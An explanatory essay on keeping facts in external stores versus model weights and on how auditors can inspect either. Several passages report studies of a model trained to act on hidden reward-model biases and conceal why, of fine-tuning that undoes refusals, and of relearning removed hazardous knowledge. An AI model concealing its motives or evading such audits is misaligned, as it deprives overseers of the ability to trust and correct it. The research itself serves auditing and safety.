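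To train this, Feldman and colleagues marked the facts in their training text and paired each one with a question that it answers, such as "When was Napoleon born?" The loss again leaves out the looked-up text. It also has a second part, called a contrastive loss, that teaches the model to form queries. Let $f_i$ be the hidden state at the marker for fact $i$, and $q_i$ the vector that the same network computes for the matching question. The score $s_{ik} = f_i \cdot q_k / \tau$ measures how well the hidden state for fact $i$ matches question $k$. For a batch of $B$ facts, one half of the contrastive loss is the average over $i$ of

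$$\ln\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{B} e^{s_{ik}}\Big) - s_{ii}.$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the formula separates good matches from near misses. The formula's value is small when the hidden state is much closer to its own question than to the other questions in the batch. The other half swaps the roles of $f$ and $q$. With this training, two passages that call for Napoleon's date of birth produce hidden states close to the same question, and therefore close to each other. Feldman and colleagues then ran the trained model over the whole text and saved its hidden state at every marker as a key.

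They also rebuilt the earlier LMLM on the same network, which has about 360 million weights, and trained both designs and an ordinary model on Wikipedia. SimpleQA, TriviaQA and PopQA are sets of short factual questions. The SimpleQA questions are deliberately difficult, and the PopQA questions used here are about little-known subjects. All scores are percentages.

| Test | Ordinary model | LMLM with triples | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM with lookups blocked |
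|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.3 | 5.6 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| PopQA | 16.2 | 26.6 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| T-REx (completing sentences) | 46.3 | 47.4 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Biographies (factual precision) | 10.0 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM outperforms the earlier design partly because its store holds more. Free text can hold facts that do not fit a triple, and the same Wikipedia text yielded about 240 million entries, up from 145 million in the earlier design.

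A version of Co-LMLM trained on 90 billion tokens of web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, about the same as GPT-4o-mini and more than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This compares a small model that has a store with larger, older commercial models that don't, on a benchmark meant to measure recall from the weights. Co-LMLM's results against ordinary text retrieval were mixed. With four retrieved passages, an ordinary model trained on the same web text beat Co-LMLM on TriviaQA (42.5% to 36.9%) and T-REx (86.4% to 54.5%), but lost on PopQA (33.9% to 50.6%) and SimpleQA (15.3% to 21.7%). Giving Co-LMLM the passages as well raised its scores on all four tests.

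### The price of a readable query

Feldman and colleagues also trained a variant that writes a question in plain English before each fact and uses it as the search query. An auditor can read this query, which is impossible with a hidden state. The variant scored lower than the hidden-state version on SimpleQA (7.5% against 21.7%), TriviaQA (15.4% against 36.9%) and biographies (25.0% against 33.3%). The gap was smallest on PopQA (43.2% against 50.6%). Forming a query took 13 times as long, because the variant had to write about 13 extra tokens.

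This is a rare direct measurement of the performance lost by making queries readable, but it probably overstates the loss. The plain-text variant passed its question to a separate, general-purpose embedding model, whereas Co-LMLM's queries and keys came from one network trained to make them match. Text queries might do better with a search model trained for them. Some loss seems likely to remain, since a hidden state can carry details of the context that a short question leaves out.

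An auditor might recover some of the lost information. Training pulls each hidden state towards a question, so the auditor could run many candidate questions through the model and see which comes closest to the query. The closest question would be only a guess at what the query contained.

The entries are also less informative than triples. A triple identifies Napoleon, the relation and the date, while a Co-LMLM entry may contain only "August 15, 1769" and a key that no one can read. To find out whose birthday it is, an auditor has to follow the entry's link to its source document. This also makes it harder to list everything the store holds about one person.

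### How empty are the weights?

For the last column of the table, Feldman and colleagues prevented the model from writing the marker, so it had to answer from its weights. Its SimpleQA score fell from 21.2% to 0.7%, so nearly all its correct answers had depended on the store. But this does not show that the weights hold fewer facts than usual, because a network of this size can hardly answer such questions from its weights anyway. The ordinary model scored only 0.3%.

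T-REx gives better evidence because the ordinary model does well on it, scoring 46.3% against the blocked model's 27.4%. But missing facts may not explain the whole gap. In the training text, a marker came before almost every fact, so the blocked model was in a situation absent from its training and may have failed to produce some facts stored in its weights.

The biography results suggest the opposite. Without lookups, Co-LMLM's factual precision was 18.7%, well above the ordinary model's 10.0%. Factual precision is the share of statements that are correct, so Co-LMLM may have scored higher by making vaguer claims, or facts may have remained in its weights. Zhao and colleagues' results do not settle the question. With its database switched off, their largest model scored slightly below its ordinary counterpart on biographies (12.8% to 14.0%), but two of their three smaller models scored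 above their counterparts.

Some facts still get into the weights through annotation errors. Feldman and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 check 790 annotations from 25 documents, and they themselves looked over several of the documents. The annotators had missed only 19 of 723 facts, but across all of Wikipedia that rate would leave millions of facts in the text for the network to learn in its weights.

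A badly written question can also leak a fact into the weights. In one text, Arun Kumar Sharma's appointment as an assistant lecturer appears before his appointment as a reader, a more senior post. The question paired with the first fact was what he did before becoming a reader. To match that question, the network has to predict the later appointment before it appears in the text, which rewards memorising that appointment.

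Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly by training models on invented authors, whose facts the network cannot have been trained on before, and tracking how well the models predicted the looked-up values. The loss on those values dropped quickly under ordinary training but stayed high when they were excluded from the training objective. The exclusion therefore seems to work where the annotation is right, and deleting the invented authors from the database was then enough to make the model forget them. A harder test would be to retrain an LMLM on a few of its missing facts and see whether others came back unusually fast, which would suggest that they had been in the weights all along.

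These models are also tiny by current standards, and it is unknown whether the approach works for large ones. Larger networks can memorise more, and they need knowledge for harder tasks than completing a sentence. Zhao and colleagues leave open which kinds of knowledge should be stored in a database.

Using hidden states as queries also makes the store harder to maintain. Developers usually adjust a model after its first training, for example to make it follow instructions, and this changes its hidden states. Its new queries may then no longer match the keys that the old version computed. Recomputing the keys means running the model over the whole text again, and the larger of Feldman and colleagues' stores has 2.2 billion entries. Feldman and colleagues call adapting such an index an important open problem. The earlier LMLM largely avoids this problem because it writes queries in words,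 which a separate, unchanged model turns into embeddings.

### What does missing knowledge protect?

One reason to keep a fact out of a model is that the fact is dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest way to do this, removing the relevant documents before training. They were concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Developers often teach a finished model to refuse or suppress dangerous material, but a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo this.

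O'Brien and colleagues filtered training data to remove text related to biological threats. They flagged documents with a list of keywords, and in some versions they then used a small classifier to choose which of those to remove. The strictest filter removed about 8% to 9% of the documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models did much worse on questions about the removed topics, but about as well on other subjects as a model trained on unfiltered data.

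The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science over 10,000 steps, but the models were still resistant to relearning it. The best methods applied to a finished model failed more than ten times sooner. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. It quickly lost its effect even when the further training used harmless Wikipedia articles.

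O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much training for a determined attacker. They think good training material may be the real obstacle. The collection they used has 24,453 documents, and producing it and its related datasets and tests cost over $200,000. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of fairly harmless stand-in knowledge, so it does not directly measure anyone's ability to cause harm.

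The protection disappeared when the prompt contained the missing knowledge. In a test of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when given a passage containing the answer, because they could use facts from the passage that they had never learned in training. Adding circuit breaking made the models fail even with the passage. No model withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the passage.

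In a system with a store, taking a dangerous fact out of the weights therefore protects people only as long as the store is guarded too. O'Brien and colleagues see this as an opportunity for companies that run their own models, which could connect a model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted researchers without giving everyone else access. Restricting knowledge in ordinary weights this way is much harder because every user gets the same weights.

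The arrangement fails once people outside the company have the model. Anyone who downloads an LMLM can attach their own store, and the model has been trained to make good use of whatever a lookup returns. How much protection comes from leaving facts out of the weights then depends on how hard those facts are to find elsewhere. If a web search finds them, leaving them out gives little protection, although O'Brien and colleagues note that the attacker could have run the same search without a model.

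Not every unwanted behaviour depends on specific facts. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but fails for general tendencies, such as a willingness to go along with harmful requests. An external store would probably have the same limit.

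### Separate compartments inside the network

Filtering facts out of the training data can't be undone once the model is trained, and a model that keeps facts in an external store has to search for them. A third approach lets the model learn everything but confines some of the knowledge to parts of the network that a developer can switch off.

Finding those parts after ordinary training is difficult. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, trained a model on 100 short stories, each repeated 128 times, and then tried to remove the neurons that had memorised them. They could remove strings of random tokens fairly cleanly, but removing natural stories damaged the model's general ability, apparently because it had memorised them with the same mechanisms it used for language in general.

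They next reserved some neurons for the repeated stories from the start and let those stories adjust only those neurons. This made matters worse. The rest of the network learned less because it never trained on the repeated stories, and it came to depend on the reserved neurons anyway, so removing them still did damage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports more encouraging results with reserved weights. Its method blocks updates to the other weights less disruptively than an earlier version of the idea. It also has an advantage over filtering, because dangerous documents that nobody had labelled still mostly changed the reserved weights.

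Ghosal and colleagues' own solution is gentler. Most neurons are active for every text, and each text also activates its own fixed selection from a pool of "sink" neurons. Training on a text updates both groups. Patterns common to many texts build up in the shared neurons. Other texts keep overwriting a one-off detail there, but it survives in the sinks, which fewer texts update. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on memorised stories and the loss on new ones. Up to half of the gap remained, so the shared neurons may still hold a good deal of the memorised material.

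The same researchers then tied the sinks to sources. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a 1-billion-weight model on Wikipedia and treated each of its 6 million or so articles as a separate source. If $h$ is the list of neuron activities inside an MLP layer and $W$ the weights that follow, the layer's output for source $s$ is

$$y = W\,(h \odot m_s).$$

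The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The mask $m_s$ is 1 for 500 shared neurons and for 100 of the 8,000 sinks, and 0 for the rest. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title picks the 100 sinks, so the same title always gives the same sinks.

Switching off an article's sinks removed most facts found only in that article and preserved those it shared with other articles. The results closely matched those of a model trained without the article. Two methods of retraining a finished model to forget facts damaged both kinds at about the same rate.

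A second experiment treated the seven Harry Potter books as one source. With the books' sinks turned off, a model trained further on part of the text learned the rest no faster than a model that had never seen the books. An ordinary model that had been retrained to forget the books regained the knowledge within 10 steps. The LMLM experiments lack this sort of evidence that the knowledge is absent.

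However, the attacker in this experiment left the sinks off. Someone who has all the weights and knows the source's name can turn them on again. Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting the relevant weights to zero for permanent removal, but their tests only switched sinks off. Zeroing would also affect other articles. Each sink serves 1 in 80 articles, or about 75,000, so every other article would lose about one of its 100 sinks each time an article was erased. After about 55 erasures, half the pool would be gone.

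The design also resembles an external store because a deployed system would need a form of retrieval. The model needs an article's mask to use what it learned from that article. The researchers supplied the right mask in the experiments, but a deployed system would have to work out which source bears on a question. The mask identifies a source for an auditor, but it doesn't provide a readable statement of what the model learned from that source. Sources are also fixed at training time. If a developer defined them by topic and a publisher later asks for one author's work to be removed, no single set of sinks corresponds to the request.

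*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) criticizes methods that confine knowledge during training because they don't help with models that already exist. The same criticism applies to LMLMs. Zhao and colleagues taught one existing model to make lookups, but that training was not designed to remove what the model already knew. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* instead proposes moving hazardous knowledge after training. Its method is for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers each contain many small networks called experts, and aims to gather the hazardous knowledge in experts that a developer can then delete.

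## What can an auditor see in the weights and what in a store?

Zhao, Feldman and their colleagues trained models to look facts up, but could not say exactly which facts had ended up in the weights anyway. Auditors of AI systems have the same problem. Auditing the information in a system means listing what it holds on a subject, finding where an item came from, and noticing what has changed since the last check. The fictional hospital might want to do all three for drug A after a patient reacts badly to it.

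### Questions and probes

The simplest way to find out what a network has learned is to ask it questions. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, cites research showing that a model's answers depend on how a question is worded, and that a model may answer wrongly even when the right answer is in its weights. Questioning therefore gives only a lower bound on what the weights contain.

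Probing looks behind the answers. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's hidden states, such as whether a proposed answer is correct. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used probes to measure how much three open models know but do not show. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and added the right answer if the model had not produced it. Given some method $S$ of scoring answers, they defined a model's knowledge of a question $q$ as the share of pairs in which a correct answer $a$ scores higher than an incorrect answer $b$:

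$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,b)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big].$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs. If the list has 2 correct wordings and 10 wrong answers, there are 20 pairs, and a method that orders 15 of them correctly scores 0.75.

A probe that reads a model's hidden states found on average 40% more knowledge than the best method that scores answers using only the model's external outputs, such as the probability it gives to an answer. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

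An auditor who only asks questions would miss such facts. But the researchers had to supply the right answer before the probe could rank it. Someone at the hospital would likewise have to think of drug B before testing whether a network favours "drug A interacts with drug B".

A probe may also work for only one kind of question. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computes a direction for correctness by averaging the difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers. In two of three small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles. A direction computed from science questions did not help with misconceptions. The paper is also listed as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that the amount of hidden knowledge is far from settled.

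### Features, circuits and written explanations

Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, do not need a list of candidate answers. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites another network's hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can rebuild the original. The few nonzero numbers often match recognisable features, which researchers name after the texts that activate them. These names can mislead. According to an overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and different teams got different maps of the same model.

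Circuit tracing estimates how much each feature contributed to one output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a case in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum with a calculation tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The trace showed that features for "ends in 91", already active when the model read the problem, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's reply. So the answer came mainly from the network's own calculation. This is valuable evidence about one answer, but it doesn't cover the model's other knowledge or the training data behind it.

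The main subject of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper is a tool that describes hidden states in English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two altered copies of the model under study. One copy reads a hidden state $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description alone, producing $R(z)$. Training rewards descriptions that make the difference between $h$ and $R(z)$ small, and the researchers measure success as

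$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. A score of 1 would mean perfect reconstruction, and 0 would be no better than always guessing the average. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so even for a single hidden state the description leaves out a good deal.

They tested the tool in an auditing game that resembles a search for stored facts. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fabricated documents about an invented Oxford study. According to the documents, the programs that score models' answers during training have 52 strange biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the target to act on most of these biases and conceal why. An AI agent acting as auditor won if it discovered that the target had stored information about the biases as a documented phenomenon.

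Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data found a secret that researchers had planted in a model 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. Sparse features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so its descriptions may draw on the copy's own memory of the training documents as well as on the target's hidden state.

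The descriptions also get specific facts wrong, which matters for an audit. When the model was given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were right more often than claims about specifics, and they recommend reading the descriptions for themes. The hospital needs the specifics, since a description that correctly mentions drug interactions but names the wrong drug could do harm. An NLA also writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

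None of these methods can produce a complete list of the facts stored in a network, because they all rely on its activity while it processes a particular text. If no prompt brings up a fact about drug A, these methods will miss it.

They do not identify sources either, though they can suggest where to look. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model took these users for native Russian speakers, so the researchers suspected that some training examples had questions translated into English but replies left in Russian. They later found such examples in the training data. In the auditing game, agents that could search the early training documents found the fabricated ones almost immediately, and adding an NLA did not help. Agents did worse when they could also search data from later training stages, because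 they mostly searched that data instead. The source-specific neurons that Ghosal and colleagues built into their network do record a source, but a developer has to plan them before training.

Changes to a model's weights are hard to interpret. A program can quickly check whether two copies differ, but further training usually alters numbers throughout the network, and no current tool can turn those differences into a list of changed facts. An auditor can ask both versions the same questions, but will notice only the changes those questions cover.

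### The same tasks in a store

Suppose the hospital's auditor saved a copy of the drug store on 1 March and returns on 1 June. In the meantime someone has added entry 4, (drug C, inhibits, enzyme E), without filling in its provenance. The auditor can find both the new entry and the missing provenance with ordinary database operations.

| Operation | What the auditor does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Listing | Selects every triple that contains drug A | Entries 1 and 3 |
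| Querying | Asks which drugs inhibit an enzyme that breaks down another drug | A with B, and C with B |
| Comparing versions | Removes from the June copy everything in the March copy | Entry 4 |
| Checking constraints | Tests every entry against fixed rules, such as "each entry must name a source" | Entry 4 breaks the rule |
| Following provenance | Traces entry 3 back through the entries it depends on | Entries 1 and 2, then studies 1 and 2 |

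A constraint can also reveal a gap. If every pair found by the query must have an interaction entry, the check shows that (drug C, interacts with, drug B) is missing. But no constraint of this kind would detect the error if a curator misread study 1 and typed "drug A" instead of "drug D". That entry would have the right form, a named source and a date, so the auditor would have to open the study to find the mistake.

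The list of entries on drug A is complete only if they all use the same name for the drug, which is not guaranteed when a program such as GraphRAG builds the store. The list also covers only the store, and a language model that answers doctors' questions from the store may hold other claims about drug A in its weights.

### Too many entries and misleading names

Large stores have too many entries for one person to read. Feldman and colleagues' smaller store, built from Wikipedia, has about 240 million. A person who checked one every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need more than 300 years to finish. Their store of 2.2 billion entries would take about 3,000 years.

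Auditors can instead check a random sample, which works well for estimating the rate of common errors but is nearly useless for finding a few bad entries. If 100 of the 240 million entries were false, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.4% chance of including any of them. Searches and constraints cover the whole store, but they find only what the auditor thought to look for, a limitation that is more severe with probes.

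Readable entries can also seem to contain more than they do. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised AI researchers for "wishful mnemonics", which the programmer Ireson-Paine summarises as names that describe what someone would like a program to do, not what it does. McDermott's test, quoted in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, is to replace a concept's name with a meaningless code such as G1073. If a network of concepts states that HAPPINESS "is a" STATE-OF-MIND, renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 leaves the program working exactly as before, but the statement that happiness is a G1073 no longer looks like an understanding of happiness.

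The same test works on the hospital's store. If "inhibits" becomes R7, "breaks down" becomes R8 and "interacts with" becomes R9, the program still has all it had to work with, which is a rule that derives R9 from R7 and R8. A pharmacist who reads "inhibits" will probably draw on their own knowledge and assume an effect strong enough to matter in patients, but the triple doesn't support this because the store doesn't record the dose. Labels on features inside a network carry the same risk, as the "God" feature illustrates, though in a store the auditor can at least inspect every rule that uses a label.

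### How much can a reader recover from an agent's notes?

Curated triples are an easy case. Notes that an agent writes about its users are less orderly. The MemAudit test, in which Ma and colleagues had a language model (the reader) reconstruct simulated users' hidden facts from such notes, helps to show where information gets lost. (A different tool from 2026, which repairs poisoned memory, has the same name.)

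Each of the 50 users has 31 facts: seven skills, seven areas of knowledge, seven past events, five traits and five preferences about how an assistant should help. Each fact is paired with a task on a related subject, which gives the user a chance to reveal the fact without being asked. A separate model, given only the task, rejects it if the wording gives the fact away. In one conversation, a user wants help deciding whether to pay off a loan early and keeps returning to fees and emergency savings. A good reader of the agent's notes should be able to infer that the user is cautious with money.

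Another model compares the reader's statement of each fact with the truth and awards 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The final score is the average over the five categories.

The five systems include an agent without memory, for comparison, and one that keeps complete transcripts. Of the other three, A-Mem writes linked notes, Mem0 extracts short facts, and Mem-T uses a small model trained to manage a layered database.

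| System | Average store per user | Score from the whole store | Score from five retrieved entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 0 | – |
| Transcripts | 155 entries of 686 characters | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-Mem | 109 entries of 429 characters | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | 204 entries of 205 characters | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T | 471 entries of 1,015 characters | 0.130 | 0.465 |

Every system completed about 99.9% of the tasks, but none scored much above 0.6, partly because of the reader's limits. The transcript system keeps every turn of every conversation, so its store contains everything a user revealed. Yet of its 1,550 facts, the reader failed to recover 481 for which another model had classified the evidence in the conversations as sufficient. People checked 30 such failures from across the benchmark and confirmed the evidence in 22. For the transcripts, most of the loss therefore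 seems to have occurred when a model read the store rather than when the system wrote it. A more capable reader might recover more from the same store.

Turning transcripts into notes made little difference when the reader had the whole store. The first three systems with memory scored within 0.013 of one another, and Ma and colleagues found that systems less than 0.03 apart could change order when they used a different judge. The notes mattered more for search, where A-Mem did best.

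The kind of fact made a larger difference. With the whole store, these three systems scored 0.76 to 0.77 on preferences but only 0.42 to 0.45 on past events. A preference such as "give me blunt feedback" is clear on its own. An event counts as recovered only if the reader also finds what it led to. A note may record the event without its consequence, and an auditor who reads such a note won't learn from it why the event matters.

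Ma and colleagues conclude that a larger and more structured store can become harder to audit. Their only evidence for this is Mem-T, whose average store holds about 478,000 characters, more than four times as many as the complete transcripts. The reader could not fit it all in at once. Mem-T's score also varied widely between users, which would be expected if the reader could take in a few of the stores but not most of them. Ma and colleagues warn that this score is not comparable with the others. The experiment shows that a store can grow larger than its source material and too large for an auditor to read at once, but not that structure made it harder to audit. An auditor could also have read the store in parts or searched it for one subject at a time, which structure is supposed to make easier.

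The absolute scores are probably too high, because the designers chose facts on which each user had a definite stance. The benchmark also covers only the first audit task, and does not test whether a reader can tell which conversation a note came from or notice that the agent has rewritten it.

### Systems designed for auditing

In *Memory-Orchestrated Semantic System (MOSS)*, Lacasse, Hatier and Baker (2026) describe a memory they call "auditable by construction". It stores one scholar's working life as 110,183 segments of conversation, 163,494 catalogued files and about five million links between segments. The original texts stay unchanged in ordinary files. Each segment in the database has a summary, a date, the names of people mentioned, labels from a list of 569 concepts and two numbers for its emotional tone.

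When the scholar asks a question, a language model chooses what to search for and how much weight to give dates, concepts or emotions. A component turns this into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and the database runs it without a language model. If the results are poor, the model can try again, up to fifteen times. The system logs each query. Unlike EffiRAG's embeddings, these queries are readable, and an auditor can run them again.

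Rerunning a query returns the same rows only if the database has not changed. MOSS adds new segments within seconds as a conversation goes on, so an auditor who wants to reproduce last month's answer needs a copy of last month's database. The auditor also needs to check the rows themselves. A search for the moments when the scholar was most worried depends on the two numbers for emotional tone, and the log records which numbers matched but not whether they describe the scholar's mood correctly. McDermott's warning about a node called HAPPINESS applies equally to a column called "affective state".

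The logs show what the agent retrieved before it answered, but the model may still have answered from its weights. Lacasse and colleagues therefore go too far in stating that the logs can always explain why the agent gave an answer.

The MOSS paper's evidence is about a year of daily use, during which the memory survived moves between several language models and hosting services. The paper reports that wrong answers were easy to trace to a bad query or a gap in the index, but gives no figures. It acknowledges the lack of a benchmark or a controlled comparison with other systems. No one outside the project has tested whether an auditor finds planted errors faster in MOSS than in an ordinary memory. The year of use does show that one person can run a logged, searchable store of this size for a long time.

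### What a store no longer contains

An auditor cannot tell from a log of searches what a system threw away. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Ikeda and Ishikawa, 2026) audits Lita, a chatbot companion that the two built and nine of their colleagues used for about a month. Lita kept facts about each user, observations about the user's habits, and a first-person account of how Lita was changing. The observations and the account had a confidence value that started at 0.3 and was supposed to rise whenever a new entry matched an old one.

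Every confidence value stayed at 0.3 because the program could not detect matches between entries. It split entries into words at the spaces and looked for at least three words in common, but the entries were in Japanese, which does not put spaces between words, so it treated each entry as a single word. When a user's store of observations was full, the program was supposed to delete the entry with the lowest confidence. Since all were equal, it deleted the oldest. It discarded 73.6% of the 402 observations. The user who talked to Lita most kept 12 of 61, and the user who talked least kept 10 of 15.

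Users could ask for a list of everything Lita currently remembered about them. The list could not show that most of the observations were gone, a limit that Ikeda and Ishikawa summarise as "contents are not dynamics". On average, users rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale. The developers missed the fault too. Four months before the audit, Ikeda checked a description of Lita against a full copy of its first-person account and did not notice that the matching had never worked, which was obvious from the log of writes.

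This was one small system with an unusual bug, and fixing the bug would not have saved every entry. When the researchers replayed the 184 entries of the first-person account with a language model judging matches, the system discarded 87 entries instead of 134. It is also unclear what counts as a correct match. Two people who judged whether one entry made another redundant agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

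Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that developers routinely report how many entries a memory writes, merges and keeps. An auditor also needs the history behind those totals, kept at least until the next audit. Anthropic guarantees only 30 days of past versions in its memory stores, so an auditor who checks every three months could miss a note that an agent wrote, used and deleted between audits.

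## Does an answer really come from the entry it cites?

Suppose a doctor asks the fictional hospital's system which drug a patient on drug A should avoid. The system retrieves entry 3, (drug A, interacts with, drug B), and its language model answers "drug B" and cites that entry. Neither the citation nor a log of searches shows whether the model used the entry or answered from its weights.

### Correct and faithful citations

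A citation is correct if the cited entry supports the answer, and faithful if the entry also helped to cause the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for a faithful citation: the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Earlier researchers had mostly tested for support, often by using a second model to compare the statement with the document. That test gives the hospital's citation the same result whether or not the model used entry 3, because it compares the same two texts in either case.

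A correct citation may be enough for the doctor, but the curators need a faithful one. If study 1 proves fraudulent and they delete entries 1 and 3, a model that relied on entry 3 no longer has a basis for naming drug B, while a model that answered from its weights will keep naming it.

### Removing an entry

To tell the two cases apart, an auditor has to run the system again with something changed. In a removal test, the auditor takes one entry out of the prompt and measures how far the answer shifts. Let $S$ be the set of retrieved entries, and let $p(y \mid q, S)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $q$. The influence of entry $i$ is the distance between the answers with and without it:

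$$I_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|\,p(y \mid q, S) - p(y \mid q, S \setminus \{i\})\,\big|.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. If the removal makes "drug B" less probable and every other answer more probable, the influence is the drop in the probability of "drug B". *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) measures distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead.

Suppose the store also contains entry 5, (drug B, interacts with, drug A), which a curator copied from a package leaflet. The table gives invented probabilities of the answer "drug B" for two networks.

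| Entries in the prompt | Network that never learned the fact | Network that learned it in training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 3 only | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 5 only | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The test works if the prompt contains only entry 3. Removing the entry lowers the probability by 0.84 in the first network and by 0.05 in the second. If the prompt contains both entries, removing either one lowers it by only 0.01 in both networks. An auditor who tests one entry at a time would conclude that neither network depends on the store, although the first can hardly answer without it. Removing both entries at once shows the difference, because the probability falls by 0.85 in the first network and by 0.06 in the second. Entries 1 and 2 could also hide the influence of entry 3, because a capable model can infer the interaction from them.

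Real documents cause the same problem. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a report that gives one figure, the share of voters who saw more mudslinging than in past elections, twice on page 7 and twice on page 34. The researchers covered up repeated facts like this one and asked models about them. Of the 32 questions GPT-6.1 Sol had answered correctly, it still got 94% right when they covered the place that the benchmark lists as evidence, but only 53% when they covered every copy they had found. In each of the four models they tested, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct after the first change but became wrong after the second. The samples were small, and some answers stayed correct after both changes because the figure was still visible somewhere.

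An auditor can look for duplicates first, or test entries in combination. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) averages a document's contribution across all combinations of the other documents. In the first network, entry 3 adds 0.84 when it is alone and 0.01 when entry 5 is present, so it scores 0.425, as does entry 5. The number of combinations doubles with each further entry, so the exact calculation soon becomes impractical.

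Removing an entry can also exaggerate its influence. Many systems instruct the model to say "I don't know" if the retrieved text lacks the answer. Without entry 3, even the second network might decline to answer. The entry would have affected whether the network answered, but not necessarily which drug it named.

### Changing an entry

A substitution test avoids this last problem. The auditor changes the stored value, in a copy of the store that no doctor uses, and checks whether the answer follows. If $v'$ is the new value and $S'$ the changed set of entries, the score is

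$$F = p(v' \mid q, S') - p(v' \mid q, S).$$

Suppose the auditor replaces "drug B" with "drug D" in both entries, and both networks had given "drug D" a probability of 0.01 before the change. The first network now gives it 0.94, for a score of 0.93. The second gives it 0.60, for a score of 0.59, and still gives "drug B" 0.35. If the auditor had changed only entry 3, a low score might have meant only that the network used entry 5 instead.

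The weakness of this test is that it creates a disagreement between the store and the weights that did not exist when the doctor asked. The second network might use entry 3 when it matches what the network learned, and not follow it only when the two conflict. When the store and the weights would each have produced the same answer on their own, neither test can establish which one the model used.

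### When the store and the weights disagree

Early results from large-scale substitution tests seemed contradictory. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts two of these tests. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages, and models ignored the change about 47% of the time. In 2024, Xie and colleagues used fluent false passages, and models followed them about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that a swapped name clashes with the rest of its passage, which makes the passage less believable.

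Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. When the question came after one false sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed that sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models first gave their own answer and were then told that a new source disagreed. Telling the models to use their own knowledge reduced the rate to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. Many of the questions were about obscure works, though, so a model may have had no firm answer of its own.

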